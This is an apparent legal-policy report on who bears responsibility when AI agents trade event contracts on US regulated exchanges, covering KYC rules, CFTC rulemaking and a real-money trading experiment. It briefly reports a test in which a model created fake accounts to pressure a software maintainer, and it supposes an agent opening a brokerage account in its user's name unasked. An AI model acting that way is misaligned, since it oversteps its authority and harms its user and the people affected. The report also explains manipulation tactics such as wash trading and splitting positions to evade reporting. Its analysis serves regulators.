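# Legal accountability when AI agents trade on regulated event-contract exchanges

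## Event contracts, AI trading agents and the parties who may be responsible

An event contract is a financial contract whose payout depends on whether, or to what extent, a stated event occurs. It usually pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing if it does not. In the United States, these contracts trade on exchanges supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and swaps. The exchanges, commonly known as prediction markets, offer contracts on elections, sports results, temperatures, inflation figures and many other events. Some traders are now AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps, such as placing orders, without a person approving each one. Congress and the CFTC wrote the rules on manipulation, supervision and customer identification with people and firms in mind. When an agent's trading breaks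 one of those rules, someone has to determine which person or firm, if any, is responsible.

### A $1 contract and its price

Event contracts are derivatives, which the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) describes as contracts whose value derives from underlying assets or variables. An event contract's value depends on an event, much as a wheat future's value depends on the price of wheat. The Commodity Exchange Act (CEA), the federal statute that the CFTC enforces, does not define "event contract". The CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a notice seeking public comment, says the agency has used the term since at least 2008 for derivatives, typically with a yes-or-no payoff, on the outcome of an event.

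An event contract might pay $1 if the temperature in New York reaches 90°F on a named day. If "Yes" costs 40 cents, the buyer stands to gain 60 cents or lose 40. Someone else must take the other side by buying "No" for 60 cents.

A trader who thinks the chance is 50% values Yes at 50 cents and buys it at 40. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% values No at 70 cents and buys it at 60. Their orders push the price up or down until neither side sees a bargain, so people read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the trader's expected return on each dollar as p/q − 1 before fees, where p is the probability the trader believes in and q is the price. For the first trader, that is 0.50/0.40 − 1, or 25%.

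A contract's price only approximates the probability of the event. Fees reduce small advantages, money stays locked up until the event, and the best buying and selling prices often differ by several cents. Traders with more money also move the price more, and a single order may shift the apparent probability in a contract that few people trade.

In the New York example, the two buyers put in 40 and 60 cents, which add up to the dollar that one of them will collect. The contract is fully collateralized because each side pays its largest possible loss at the outset. A trader in wheat futures deposits a fraction of the contract's value and may owe more if the price moves the wrong way. The holder of a fully collateralized event contract never owes more, so an agent given $500 can lose all of it but cannot put its user in debt. The CFTC treats such contracts as a separate class for data reporting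 under a final rule that Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026) announced on 23 November. The rule also requires exchanges to collect trader identity data, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026).

Traders can exit a contract before it settles. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a trader on Kalshi, the largest US exchange for event contracts, leaves a Yes position by buying No. The exchange pairs the two contracts, cancels them and releases $1. Suppose a trader bought Yes at 40 cents and its price has risen to 55, so that No costs 45. After buying No, the trader has paid 85 cents for a pair worth $1 and keeps 15 cents. Anyone who later examines the trading therefore needs to know the trader's earlier position to tell whether a purchase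 of No was a new bet against the event or the end of an old bet on it.

### The path of an order

When a user trades through a broker, the order passes through the broker, the exchange and a clearing house. The user keeps money in an account at the broker, a registered firm that carries customer accounts or passes customer orders to the exchange. The broker checks that the account can cover the order and sends it to the exchange, which matches it with an opposing order. The clearing house then becomes the counterparty to both traders, holds the full dollar, and pays it to the winning side after the exchange has determined the outcome. If the broker's customer won, the broker credits the customer's account.

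Many event-contract exchanges also admit customers without a broker. The user opens an account with the exchange and sends it orders through a phone app or an API, an interface by which one program sends instructions to another. Matching and clearing work as before, but there is no broker to know the customer and check the order. Kalshi once depended heavily on orders from Robinhood, a retail broker, but *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) observes that this is much less true today. Robinhood reported $16.4 billion of event-contract trading in the third quarter of 2026, compared with roughly $142 billion at Kalshi.

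### The size of the market

By the CFTC's count, US exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025. Trading has also grown. Analysts at the bank Macquarie put consumer volume in November 2026 at a record $30.8 billion, up 475% from a year earlier (Sieroty, 2026, *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*). Kalshi accounted for $20.1 billion of that. Sports made up 58% of Kalshi's volume, down from 91% at the start of the year.

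Gouker's total for Kalshi comes to about $47 billion a month, more than twice Macquarie's number for November, so the two must measure different things. Some tallies probably use each contract's $1 payout, and others use the price the buyer paid.

Trading volume also rises and falls with sports and elections. Volume on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket doubled between May and July 2026, mostly because of sports (Radde, 2026, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, Pew Research Center). The midterm elections drew $2.7 billion on the two markets, compared with $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections, and traders had already put about $3.1 billion into contracts on 2028 (Radde, 2026, *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*).

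### Who regulates the trading

The CFTC claims exclusive jurisdiction over event contracts. The CEA's definition of a swap covers any contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Congress gave the agency exclusive jurisdiction over swaps and futures that trade on a designated contract market (DCM), the kind of exchange that may serve the general public. The CFTC argues that if event contracts are swaps or futures, state gambling regulators have no authority over them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has sole jurisdiction over security-based swaps and shares authority over mixed swaps.

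A DCM can list a new contract by filing its own certification, at least one business day before listing, that the contract complies with the law. In return, it has continuing duties to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, enforce their terms, and monitor trading to prevent manipulation and price distortion. Because of these duties, the exchange may be blamed when an agent misbehaves.

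Several states regard sports contracts as sports betting, which they license and tax. The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, agreed with Nevada in 2026 that Kalshi's sports contracts are wagers, not swaps. In September the same court held that two tribes were likely to succeed against Kalshi under the federal law on Indian gaming. Kalshi intends to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, and ReadWrite's *Event Contracts* (2026) lists states and the National Football League among those urging review. The CFTC responded in October by proposing to write its exclusive jurisdiction into its regulations, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the agency also excluded licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and proposed to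 include event contracts in it.

This dispute affects accountability because federal manipulation law covers these contracts mainly as swaps or futures. If the Supreme Court sides with the states, a gambling regulator may oversee an AI agent's trades in football contracts, while the CFTC would still oversee trades in inflation contracts on the same exchange.

### The rule of 4 December 2026

Congress also gave the CFTC power to prohibit event contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or similar activity, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The agency implemented this power in 2011 with Regulation 40.11, which the Ninth Circuit read as a flat ban on gaming contracts. On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule amending that regulation and adding an appendix to it, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts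 Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

Under the new rule, the CFTC first asks whether a contract involves one of the listed activities and, if it does, whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. A contract is therefore not prohibited automatically because it involves a listed activity. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, reports that a contract involves an activity only if an occurrence or contingency in that activity determines how the contract settles. The CFTC had already announced a rule on the meaning of "involve" in June, in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

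The fullest account so far of how the test applies to sports is a letter to the Ninth Circuit, quoted by Sieroty, from William Havemann, a lawyer for Kalshi, which is an interested party. According to the letter, the CFTC considers contracts on the overall results of professional and college games unlikely to fail the test, but contracts on player injuries, officiating decisions, physical altercations, school sports or discrete actions by particular participants do fail it. One person can bring about most of these outcomes alone, or know of them in advance. Contracts on casino games of chance are also excluded. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the *Federal Register*, and until then the 2011 text remains in force.

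A day earlier, the CFTC had proposed a 226-page rule on retail customers. According to Gayed, the rule would restrict advertising, paid influencer promotion and credit card funding, and also address direct clearing, in which customers trade without a broker.

### Language models trading real money

AI agents already trade event contracts, and ordinary customers can use them. In September 2026, the investing app Public began letting its users deploy agents on Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). The best public record of what such agents do comes from Prediction Arena, an experiment by the company Arcada Labs with researchers from Harvard.

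Zhang and colleagues gave each of six language models $10,000 of real money on Kalshi and let it trade from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, a program gave the model current prices, its own holdings, its recent results and a summary of past mistakes. The model could search the web, keep notes and place trades. The researchers instructed it to act as an autonomous trader and maximise profit. They described two ways to do this, which were betting on outcomes and holding to the end, or trading on price movements and getting out early. No human overrode an individual trade. On Kalshi, the models chose from 29 contract series picked by the researchers. From 9 February they also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could search the whole market.

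| Model (developer) | Trades on Kalshi | Return on Kalshi, 57 days | Return on Polymarket, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu AI) | 361 | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 checkpoint (xAI) | 424 | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 452 | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 886 | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 664 | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 129 | −30.8% | no trades |

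Every model lost money on Kalshi. Weather contracts made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions, so this half of the experiment was largely a test of weather forecasting. Models that predicted correctly the first time tended to do better, and the amount of web research made no visible difference.

The paper reports that losses averaged only 1.1% on Polymarket, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi in the same four weeks. That comparison is hard to reconcile with the rest of its results, in which the average account was already down 13.8% by 14 February and finished about 24% down. Zhang and colleagues cannot tell whether the models picked better contracts on Polymarket or got better prices. The models also traded much less there, making 481 trades in total against 2,916 on Kalshi over the longer period, and a model that rarely trades loses little.

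Newer models have since replaced all six, and the returns are a poor guide to what an agent earns at the end of 2026. For the question of responsibility, the profits matter less than the fact that six commercial models made nearly three thousand trades on a federally regulated exchange, acting on a general instruction to make money.

The models traded within limits. The software around each model blocked any trade that would put more than 15% of the account into one market or that the account could not pay for. The model could not borrow, add capital or move money out. It could call only approved tools and never had direct access to the exchange. People monitored the runs.

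A cap on each market does not limit combined exposure to markets that move together. On 11 February, the Grok 4.20 account fell 9% in little over five hours when a group of correlated positions settled against it. None of the limits that Zhang and colleagues list tested whether an order was lawful. They argue that the accounts were too small to move prices, which is reasonable at $10,000. The design also happened to rule out spoofing, which means placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before execution. Spoofing requires an order that waits to be filled, and the agents could place only orders for immediate execution. Zhang and colleagues plan to add waiting orders, and a commercial agent that can already use them has the means to spoof.

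### How much the software decides

"Trading bot" covers very different products, and the differences affect what anyone can prove about a person's intentions.

The simplest trading program is the fixed-rule bot. A person writes all the rules, such as "buy Yes whenever it costs less than 30 cents and the official forecast is above 90°F," and the program follows them. It is not an AI agent in the sense used here, because it makes no choices of its own. Its author's intent can be learned by reading the code.

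Other agents use a model's judgment but act within rules that a person has approved. Raven-Agent, the system that Wang and colleagues built for Polymarket, works this way. A language model estimates the probability that a contract will pay, and ordinary code does the rest. The code ranks the candidates by expected return per month and fixes the stake with a formula:

stake = ¼ × (p − q)/(1 − q) × W

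Here W is the money available, and the stake is zero if p is below q. With $1,000 available, a price of 40 cents and an estimate of 50%, the agent stakes about $42. Further checks cap the size of each trade, the total at risk and the amount staked on any one event. They also close positions that have lost too much and halt new trades after a large overall loss. The model cannot override these checks, and the system records why it refused an order. Wang and colleagues replayed a small sample of 42 archived trades under these rules and got a return of 15.9%, while betting a flat $10 on every favourable forecast lost 10.7%. The record of refusals may be more useful to an investigator than the returns, because it shows which limits a person chose and when those limits applied.

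Other agents choose their own strategy, as the models in Prediction Arena did. They had a goal, some advice and a few hard limits, but no tactics written by a person in advance. They decided which contract to buy, which side to take, when to buy and how to exit.

Real products will often mix these. An agent may have strict limits on trade size but complete freedom over timing, and much manipulation involves timing. It helps to break a disputed trade into its separate choices and ask whether a person made each one in advance.

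### Maria's agent and the five who may answer

This report uses one example throughout. Maria has some savings and no trading experience. She signs up with a firm that offers an AI trading agent, connects the agent to her account at a broker, and tells it to make money on event contracts. She gives no further instructions. The agent chooses its own strategy and sends orders through the broker to an exchange. Some weeks later, the exchange's staff notice a pattern in her account that would look like manipulation if a person had produced it.

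| Party | Who it is in the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| User | Maria | The money, the goal, and whether the agent runs at all |
| Provider | The firm that supplies the agent | The standing instructions, the tools and the built-in limits |
| Developer | The firm that trained the model inside the agent | How the model behaves in general, before anyone adapts it to trading |
| Broker | The firm that carries Maria's account | Which customers and connections it accepts, and the checks an order must pass |
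| Exchange | The DCM where the orders trade | Which contracts it lists, who may trade, and the surveillance of trading |

One party can hold several of these roles. A provider that trains its own model is also the developer. If Maria were a programmer who had built the agent around a rented model, she would be the user and the provider, and would share the role of developer. If she traded on an exchange that admits customers directly, there would be no broker.

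The agent is missing from the table because it is not a legal person. A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings qualify, and so do corporations, because legislatures decided that they should. The CEA's definition of "person" lists individuals, associations, partnerships, corporations and trusts, and no federal statute makes software a legal person. A court therefore cannot hear a case against Maria's agent. The agent could not pay a fine either, because the money in the account belongs to Maria. The exchange can cut off the agent's access, but that stops Maria from trading.

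The word "agent" can mislead here because in ordinary agency law an agent is a person who acts for somebody else and is still liable for their own wrongs. If a human trader manipulates a market for an employer, the CFTC can charge the trader first and then consider whether the employer is also liable. In Maria's case there is no human trader to charge, so the CFTC has to start with the five parties in the table, who may all have been unaware of the orders when the AI agent placed them.

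## Opening the account: establishing who the customer is

Before Maria's agent can trade, a broker must establish who she is and open an account in her name. The identity checks are known as know your customer (KYC). If the exchange's staff later have doubts about the agent's orders, they will start with the account file. KYC rules require firms to identify the account's owner, but mostly not the person or software that chooses the trades.

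### What a broker collects and verifies

The main identification rule comes from anti-money-laundering law. In 2001 Congress directed the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying people who open accounts at financial institutions. The standards for futures brokers are in *Rules for Futures Commission Merchants and Introducing Brokers in Commodities* (2020), at 31 CFR 1026.220, administered by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The rule applies to futures commission merchants (FCMs), which carry customers' accounts and hold their money, and to introducing brokers, which pass on customers' orders and leave the money with an FCM.

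Before opening Maria's account, the broker must collect her name, date of birth, street address and taxpayer number. A foreign customer can give a passport number instead of a taxpayer number, and a company gives its place of business.

The broker must then verify her identity within a reasonable time before or after the account opens. It can inspect a passport or driver's licence, or compare her details with a credit agency's records or a public database. It also needs written procedures for customers who never meet its staff, as most customers of a trading app never do. The broker must form a reasonable belief that it knows who she is. FinCEN's *Questions And Answers Regarding The Customer Identification Program Rule* explains that a broker need not confirm every item, only enough to support that belief. The broker may also use a digital certificate, an electronic credential in which a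 third party vouches for someone's identity, provided the third party checks people as carefully as the broker would.

A broker that cannot form a reasonable belief that it knows who a customer is needs procedures for refusing or closing the account and for deciding whether to report suspicious activity. Brokers must keep identifying information for five years after an account closes. According to an article on Mondaq, the CFTC's director of enforcement has named wilful failures in know-your-customer and anti-money-laundering compliance as one of five priorities.

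The rule lets a broker allow trading while verification is still under way. This is risky with event contracts because many settle quickly. An agent using a false name could open an account in the morning, bet on the day's temperature and withdraw its winnings before the broker finished the check. A broker can prevent this by blocking trades, or at least withdrawals, until it has verified the customer.

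Maria has probably already given her details to the firm that supplies her agent, but the broker cannot rely on that firm's checks if it is an ordinary software company. The broker may rely only on another financial institution that has its own anti-money-laundering duties and a federal regulator, and that certifies its compliance every year under a contract.

### The account holder and the person who trades

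In July 2002 the Treasury and the CFTC proposed requiring brokers to identify anyone with authority to trade in an account, as well as the person who opened it. One commenter called this too broad. The final version, FinCEN and CFTC's *Customer Identification Programs For Futures Commission Merchants and Introducing Brokers* (2003), covers only "a person that opens a new account", to match the wording of the statute. That normally means the named account holder, and it excludes someone who only fills in the forms.

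The 2002 draft might have required Maria's broker to identify the firm behind her agent if that firm had authority over her trades. Under the final rule, the broker can comply fully without learning that the agent exists. Maria would be the customer even if the agent completed the application for her.

This gap is wider for existing customers. A broker does not have to verify an existing customer again if it still reasonably believes that it knows who the customer is. FinCEN applies this rule even when the customer opens another account for a different product. If Maria had opened her account years ago to trade by hand, she could connect an agent today without a new identity check.

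When an individual opens an account for "an entity that is not a legal person", the rule treats that individual as the customer. The provision exists for groups such as civic clubs, but if someone tried to open an account for the agent itself, the broker would likewise have to identify the human applicant.

A requirement added in 2016 supports a broker that wants to ask customers about agents. Brokers must understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship, use that understanding to build a risk profile, and monitor the account for suspicious transactions. If a novice with modest savings traded as often as the models in Prediction Arena did, a broker could hardly judge whether the activity was suspicious without knowing that software was placing the trades.

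### Exchanges that admit customers directly

The identification rule defines an account as a formal relationship with a futures commission merchant (FCM). A trader who deals directly with an exchange and its clearing house has no such relationship, so the rule does not apply.

Goldsmith Romero (2023), then a CFTC commissioner, objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero on Rushed Rulemaking* that clearing houses had no obligation to run KYC or anti-money-laundering checks. She feared that ordinary traders' money would be pooled with money from criminals or terrorists, and that the authorities might seize all of it. The CFTC's general counsel thought the agency might have the power to require these checks, but the CFTC postponed the question.

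The gap remained two years later. The CFTC staff's *Request for Comment on the Direct Clearing of Derivatives by Retail Participants*, issued in December 2025, lists KYC among the broker's duties that direct clearing leaves uncovered. Existing rules would require the clearing house to perform only some of those duties. By then, ten clearing houses had registered to clear fully collateralized contracts for retail traders, three of them in 2024.

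An exchange's checks on direct customers therefore rest largely on its own rulebook. It still has reason to make them, because two other requirements are hard to meet without knowing who the trader is. CFTC regulations require a DCM to obtain each trader's consent to its jurisdiction before granting access, and sanctions law bars American firms from dealing with people on the government's lists. But a broker that checks carelessly breaks a Treasury regulation, whereas an exchange may have broken only its own rules. To act against the exchange, the CFTC would have to rely on the exchange's general duty to enforce its rulebook.

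The CFTC's proposal of 3 December 2026 would bring a broker back into the process. According to Cryptured's *CFTC proposes rules for direct retail derivatives clearing* (2026), retail traders could remain direct members of the clearing house but would have to trade through a designated futures commission merchant (FCM) or introducing broker. That firm would sign them up and give them a risk disclosure before the clearing house accepted their first position. The choice is notable because Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, had earlier called to "revisit" the design of clearing through a central intermediary, as quoted in a letter to the agency from FIA (2026), the futures industry's trade association.

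The proposal might still leave some traders outside the Treasury's rule. FinCEN's *Guidance on the Application of the Customer Identification Program Rule* (2019) says that an introducing broker that does not introduce an account to an FCM has no customers or accounts under that rule. A designated introducing broker that sent traders directly to a clearing house would seem to fit that description. The CFTC may intend to fill the gap itself, since the proposal's title, as reported in Newsroom America's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections* (2026), includes the words "Customer Protection & Identification". Commenters could ask whether it does during the comment period, which runs for 60 days from publication in the *Federal Register*.

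### Identity data under section 16.03(g)

The data reporting rule of 23 November 2026 requires exchanges themselves to identify their customers, under section 16.03(g) of the CFTC's regulations. Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets*, a law firm's summary of the July proposal, lists the information an exchange would have to collect from every customer. The exchange would keep this information for the life of the contract and at least five years afterwards. The CFTC wants it in order to detect insider trading, watch traders who use several exchanges, and prevent wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to create a false impression of activity.

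The table compares the proposed list with the Treasury's rule for brokers.

| Information | Broker, under the Treasury rule | Exchange, under the CFTC proposal | Use when an agent does the trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Yes | Identifies the owner of the account, but not who chose the trades |
| Date of birth and taxpayer number | Yes | Not listed | Distinguish people with the same name and link one person's accounts |
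| Physical address | Yes | Yes | May link accounts, though the agent probably runs elsewhere |
| Email and phone | Not required | Yes | Give staff a way to reach the user, unless the agent answers the messages |
| Occupation and employer | Not required | Yes | Suggest what the user may know about an event, but not what the provider's staff know |
| Guarantors | Not required | Yes | Seldom useful, because fully collateralized contracts leave no debt to guarantee |
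| Anyone with a financial interest of 10% or more | Not required for an individual's account | Yes | May expose a hidden backer, and possibly a provider that takes a share of profits |

Occupation and employer are the most striking additions. DeFi Rate's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders* notes that they go beyond the basic details many traders expect to give when they open an account. Kalshi introduced its own employer checks in June 2026, shortly before the proposal appeared in the *Federal Register* on 1 July. An employer check works well against people who trade on what they learn at work. If Maria worked for a company whose sales figures were the subject of a contract, the exchange could stop her from trading it. Her agent complicates this because, if connected to her work email, it could find the figures without her asking. And if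 an employee of the agent's provider fed it information, checking Maria's employer would not help.

Collecting information is also less demanding than verifying it. Seward & Kissel describe a duty to collect and maintain the data, but no equivalent of the broker's duty to form a reasonable belief about the customer's identity. An exchange could have a complete file even if the customer had invented an employer and the exchange never checked.

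Nothing on the proposed list records whether the customer uses software to trade. The CFTC published a technical guidebook with the final rule. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Data Reporting for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the guidebook covers a "Customer Account Reference" and the event-contract data, but the announcement mentions no field for an automated trader. An exchange's compliance staff should check the guidebook's file specifications for one, and if there is none, they can add the question to their own application form.

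The CFTC asks who directs the trading of large positions. Its regulations define an account controller as a natural person who actually directs the trading, and no natural person does that for Maria's agent in the ordinary sense. Most retail customers will never face the question, because the July proposal set the threshold for large-position reports at 125,000 contracts, or $125,000 for contracts that the exchange measures by value. But contracts on unlikely outcomes can cost one cent each, so an agent that buys them could reach the 125,000-contract threshold for $1,250.

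The new reporting regime begins on 29 January 2027, according to Tupikova. That matches the proposal, which gave exchanges 60 days from publication to comply with most of the rule. The proposal delayed the large-position reports until 26 July 2027 or six months after publication, whichever came later. The identity data may have a separate timetable. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, refers to a "12-month trader-ID registry", which probably means that exchanges have a year to build it. Exchanges already send the CFTC trade data and reference files every day under section 16.02.

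### Lent logins and borrowed names

An account file can be accurate and still identify the wrong person as the trader. Suppose Maria passes every check and then gives someone else her password or her API key, a secret code that the exchange accepts as proof that an order comes from her account. That person can then trade as Maria. The file still lists her correct name, address and employer, but she no longer controls the account.

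An exchange cannot treat every shared key as misconduct, because customers commonly connect an agent by giving it their key. Maria's key might be on her own laptop, on the servers of a firm that runs agents for thousands of people, or with a friend whom the exchange has banned. The key is valid in each case, so the exchange can tell these situations apart only if it issues separate keys for agents, asks who will hold them and cancels any it finds in use elsewhere. Separate keys also let the exchange cut off an agent without locking Maria out of her account.

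Borrowed identities are harder to discover. Suppose a trader pays twenty acquaintances to open accounts and hand over control of them, and all twenty pass the identity check with genuine documents. The trader could use the accounts to get around a ban, collect sign-up bonuses or avoid a reporting threshold. For example, large-position reports begin at 125,000 contracts, so a position of 500,000 split into 100,000 in each of five accounts would go unreported unless the exchange worked out that one person controlled them.

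The trader could also have the accounts trade with one another. If one buys Yes at 40 cents while another buys No at 60, together they spend $1 on a pair of contracts that is certain to pay $1. The trade costs the trader only the fees, but other people see a new trade that implies a 40% chance.

People used borrowed accounts long before AI agents existed, but somebody had to operate each one. Now one person can run an agent in every account and vary the timing and size of orders so that the accounts appear unrelated.

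Customer files can help the exchange find accounts that share an owner, for example by showing that several customers have the same phone number, address or bank account. The question about 10% interests is useful even when customers lie, because the CEA makes it a crime to wilfully give false information to an exchange that is carrying out its official duties. Technical clues have become less reliable. Orders from many accounts on one server used to suggest a single owner, but they may now come from a thousand unconnected customers of the same provider, whose agents use the same model and sometimes make the same trade at the same moment.

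### An account that nobody authorised

An agent with access to Maria's email, phone messages and stored documents has most of what it needs to complete an online application. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which a model created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a software project. Those accounts were not at a financial firm, where an applicant has to pass an identity check.

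If an agent invented a customer, a competent identity check should reject the application because the name, date of birth and taxpayer number would not belong to the same real person. If the agent used Maria's details without asking her, the application might pass because every detail would be genuine. The broker would then reasonably believe that it knew its customer, even though Maria did not know the account existed.

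Whether Maria is bound by the account agreement depends on how far the agent's conduct counts as hers. Under the federal E-Sign Act of 2000, a contract does not fail merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. If Maria told the agent to find a suitable exchange and start trading, opening an account was probably within her instructions. If she asked only for a weather forecast, it is hard to see why the account should be hers. A court might decide otherwise if she later discovered the account and kept the winnings, since people can approve an unauthorised act afterwards.

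The Treasury's rule lists contacting the customer as one way to verify identity. An email reply is poor evidence that Maria knows about the account if the agent reads and answers her email. A live video call, or a code mailed to an address confirmed from another source, gives the broker better evidence.

### Companies with hidden owners

Companies can also open accounts. A broker may verify a company from its certified articles of incorporation, which prove that the company exists but may not name its owners. A separate Treasury rule, 31 CFR 1010.230, therefore requires brokers to identify every individual who owns 25% or more of the company, and one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. The CFTC's proposed list for exchanges sets the ownership threshold at 10%. Without that list, an exchange might know only the company's name. If five people each owned a fifth of a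 company, the proposal would require the exchange to record all five, while the broker would not have to identify any of them as an owner.

Brokers get little help from the government in checking what a company tells them. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a federal register of company owners, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a state must still report their owners, and they need not name American ones. Someone who forms a Delaware company to run trading agents does not have to tell FinCEN who owns it.

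### Could a company have no owner at all?

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that software could in effect run a limited liability company (LLC) that has no owners. A founder sets up an LLC as its only owner, or "member", and adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides. The founder transfers the program and some money to the company and then resigns. The software is still not a legal person, but it controls the LLC, which is a legal person and can open a trading account.

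One objection is that the model statute many states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this rule as a default that the operating agreement can override, and has also suggested making two LLCs each other's members, so that neither is ever without one.

Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), replied that Bayern misreads the law. He argued that legislatures wrote LLC statutes for businesses that people own, and that courts would not interpret a provision about missing members as allowing software to run companies. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), agreed with Bayern but found the result alarming. States and countries compete for company registration fees, so a founder whose own state closed the loophole could register elsewhere.

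The disagreement is mainly about whether a court would follow the statute's literal text or its evident purpose. Scherer has the stronger argument about what legislators intended, but Bayern's reading has real support in the text. No American court appears to have settled the question.

Even if Bayern is right, a company run entirely by software would have trouble opening an account honestly. It needs a taxpayer number, and the Internal Revenue Service requires the applicant to name a human as the responsible party. A broker also has to identify an individual who manages the company, and this company has no such individual.

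It is easier to open the account first, while the founder is still the sole member and manager. The founder answers every question truthfully and resigns a month later. Brokers update customer information according to risk, so a quiet account might go years without a review. A firm can guard against this by requiring company customers to report any change of owner or manager and by suspending the account when no individual is left in either role. Otherwise, investigators may find only a former owner and have to work out who is liable for what the company did after the founder left.

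### The record for Maria's account

Maria trades through a broker, so the broker holds the evidence of her identity. A careful exchange would also keep its own record, including several things the law does not clearly require.

| Part of the record | What it contains | Does the exchange have to hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Maria's legal name and physical address | Yes, under section 16.03(g) as proposed |
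| Verification | Date of birth, the broker's name, the method it used and the date | No; the broker must keep this evidence |
| Contact | Email and phone number, with a note of when Maria last replied in person | Email and phone only |
| Work | Occupation, employer and any contracts closed to her as a result | Occupation and employer only |
| Money | Source of deposits, anyone with a 10% interest, and how the provider earns its fee | The 10% interest only |
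| Access | Each login and API key, who holds it, and when it was issued and cancelled | Not on the proposed list |
| Agent | The provider's name, the date of connection and a copy of the delegation record, Maria's signed statement of what the agent may do | Not on the proposed list |

The exchange should date every change to its record of a customer's agent and the agent's provider, and keep the earlier entries. A customer might replace her agent in March, after it had placed suspicious orders in February. If the exchange had overwritten the old entry, its staff would ask the new provider to explain orders that another firm's software had placed.

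## Identifying the agent and linking its orders to a responsible person

When Maria's agent places an order, the exchange receives a message listing the contract, side, price, quantity and account. The message could look identical if Maria placed the order by hand. Exchange staff who later question the order need to find out whether the agent placed it, what software the agent was running and who had authorised it. Futures exchanges have long required automated orders to carry an identifier for a person. Since 2024, researchers, companies and a US standards agency have been working on identifiers for AI agents themselves.

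### CME's operator identifiers

CME Group runs four US futures exchanges. Under its Rule 576, every order sent to Globex, its electronic trading system, must carry an operator ID of 2 to 18 characters. Traders often call the ID "Tag 50", after the message field that holds it. CME Group's *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020) explains that the ID is usually issued by the clearing member, a firm that clears trades for itself and its customers. The clearing member must be able to tell CME immediately who is behind an ID and must keep the records for at least five years. Other traders cannot see the ID.

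Someone who trades by hand or runs an automated trading system alone uses an individual ID. CME defines an automated trading system as a computer system that generates or routes messages without human intervention. The person running one typically switches strategies on and off, adjusts their settings and watches the live trading. People who run a system together share a team ID, and each new shift needs a different ID. A separate marker shows whether a person or a program submitted the order.

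An operator ID therefore leads to whoever was watching the software at the time, but gives no information about the software. CME does not let the person who pays for a system, or makes decisions about it, be listed as head trader on every shift. Someone who covers a long period alone must be able to show that they had an effective way to monitor the system throughout. A person who is neither operating nor monitoring the system should not be listed as its operator.

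This rule would fit Maria's agent badly. The agent may trade at 3 a.m., when she is asleep. The provider may have staff on duty, but it is unclear whether an employee who looks after ten thousand customers' agents counts as monitoring hers. CME lets one person run any number of systems if that person can monitor them effectively. An alarm that wakes Maria after a $50 loss might satisfy CME, but its guidance describes trading desks with shifts and does not discuss this case.

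Exchanges enforce these rules with fines of up to $500,000, according to Christopher Waitz of Eventus, which sells trading surveillance software. He says that the exchange groups Cboe and ICE also require operator IDs. Some event contracts may already fall under Rule 576. Gayed reports that Interactive Brokers routes orders to CME, Kalshi and its own exchange, ForecastEx, and any order that reaches Globex, CME's trading platform, needs an operator ID.

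### Form 102 and the controller of a large account

Rules the CFTC adopted in 2013 require electronic reports on who owns and controls an account, but only if the account is large or busy. The CFTC's *Supporting Statement* (2020) describes three parts of the main report, Form 102. Part A covers accounts selected by the size of their positions, part B covers accounts selected by trading volume, and part S covers certain swap accounts. Brokers and clearing firms file the form, and the CFTC can then send the trader a longer questionnaire, Form 40.

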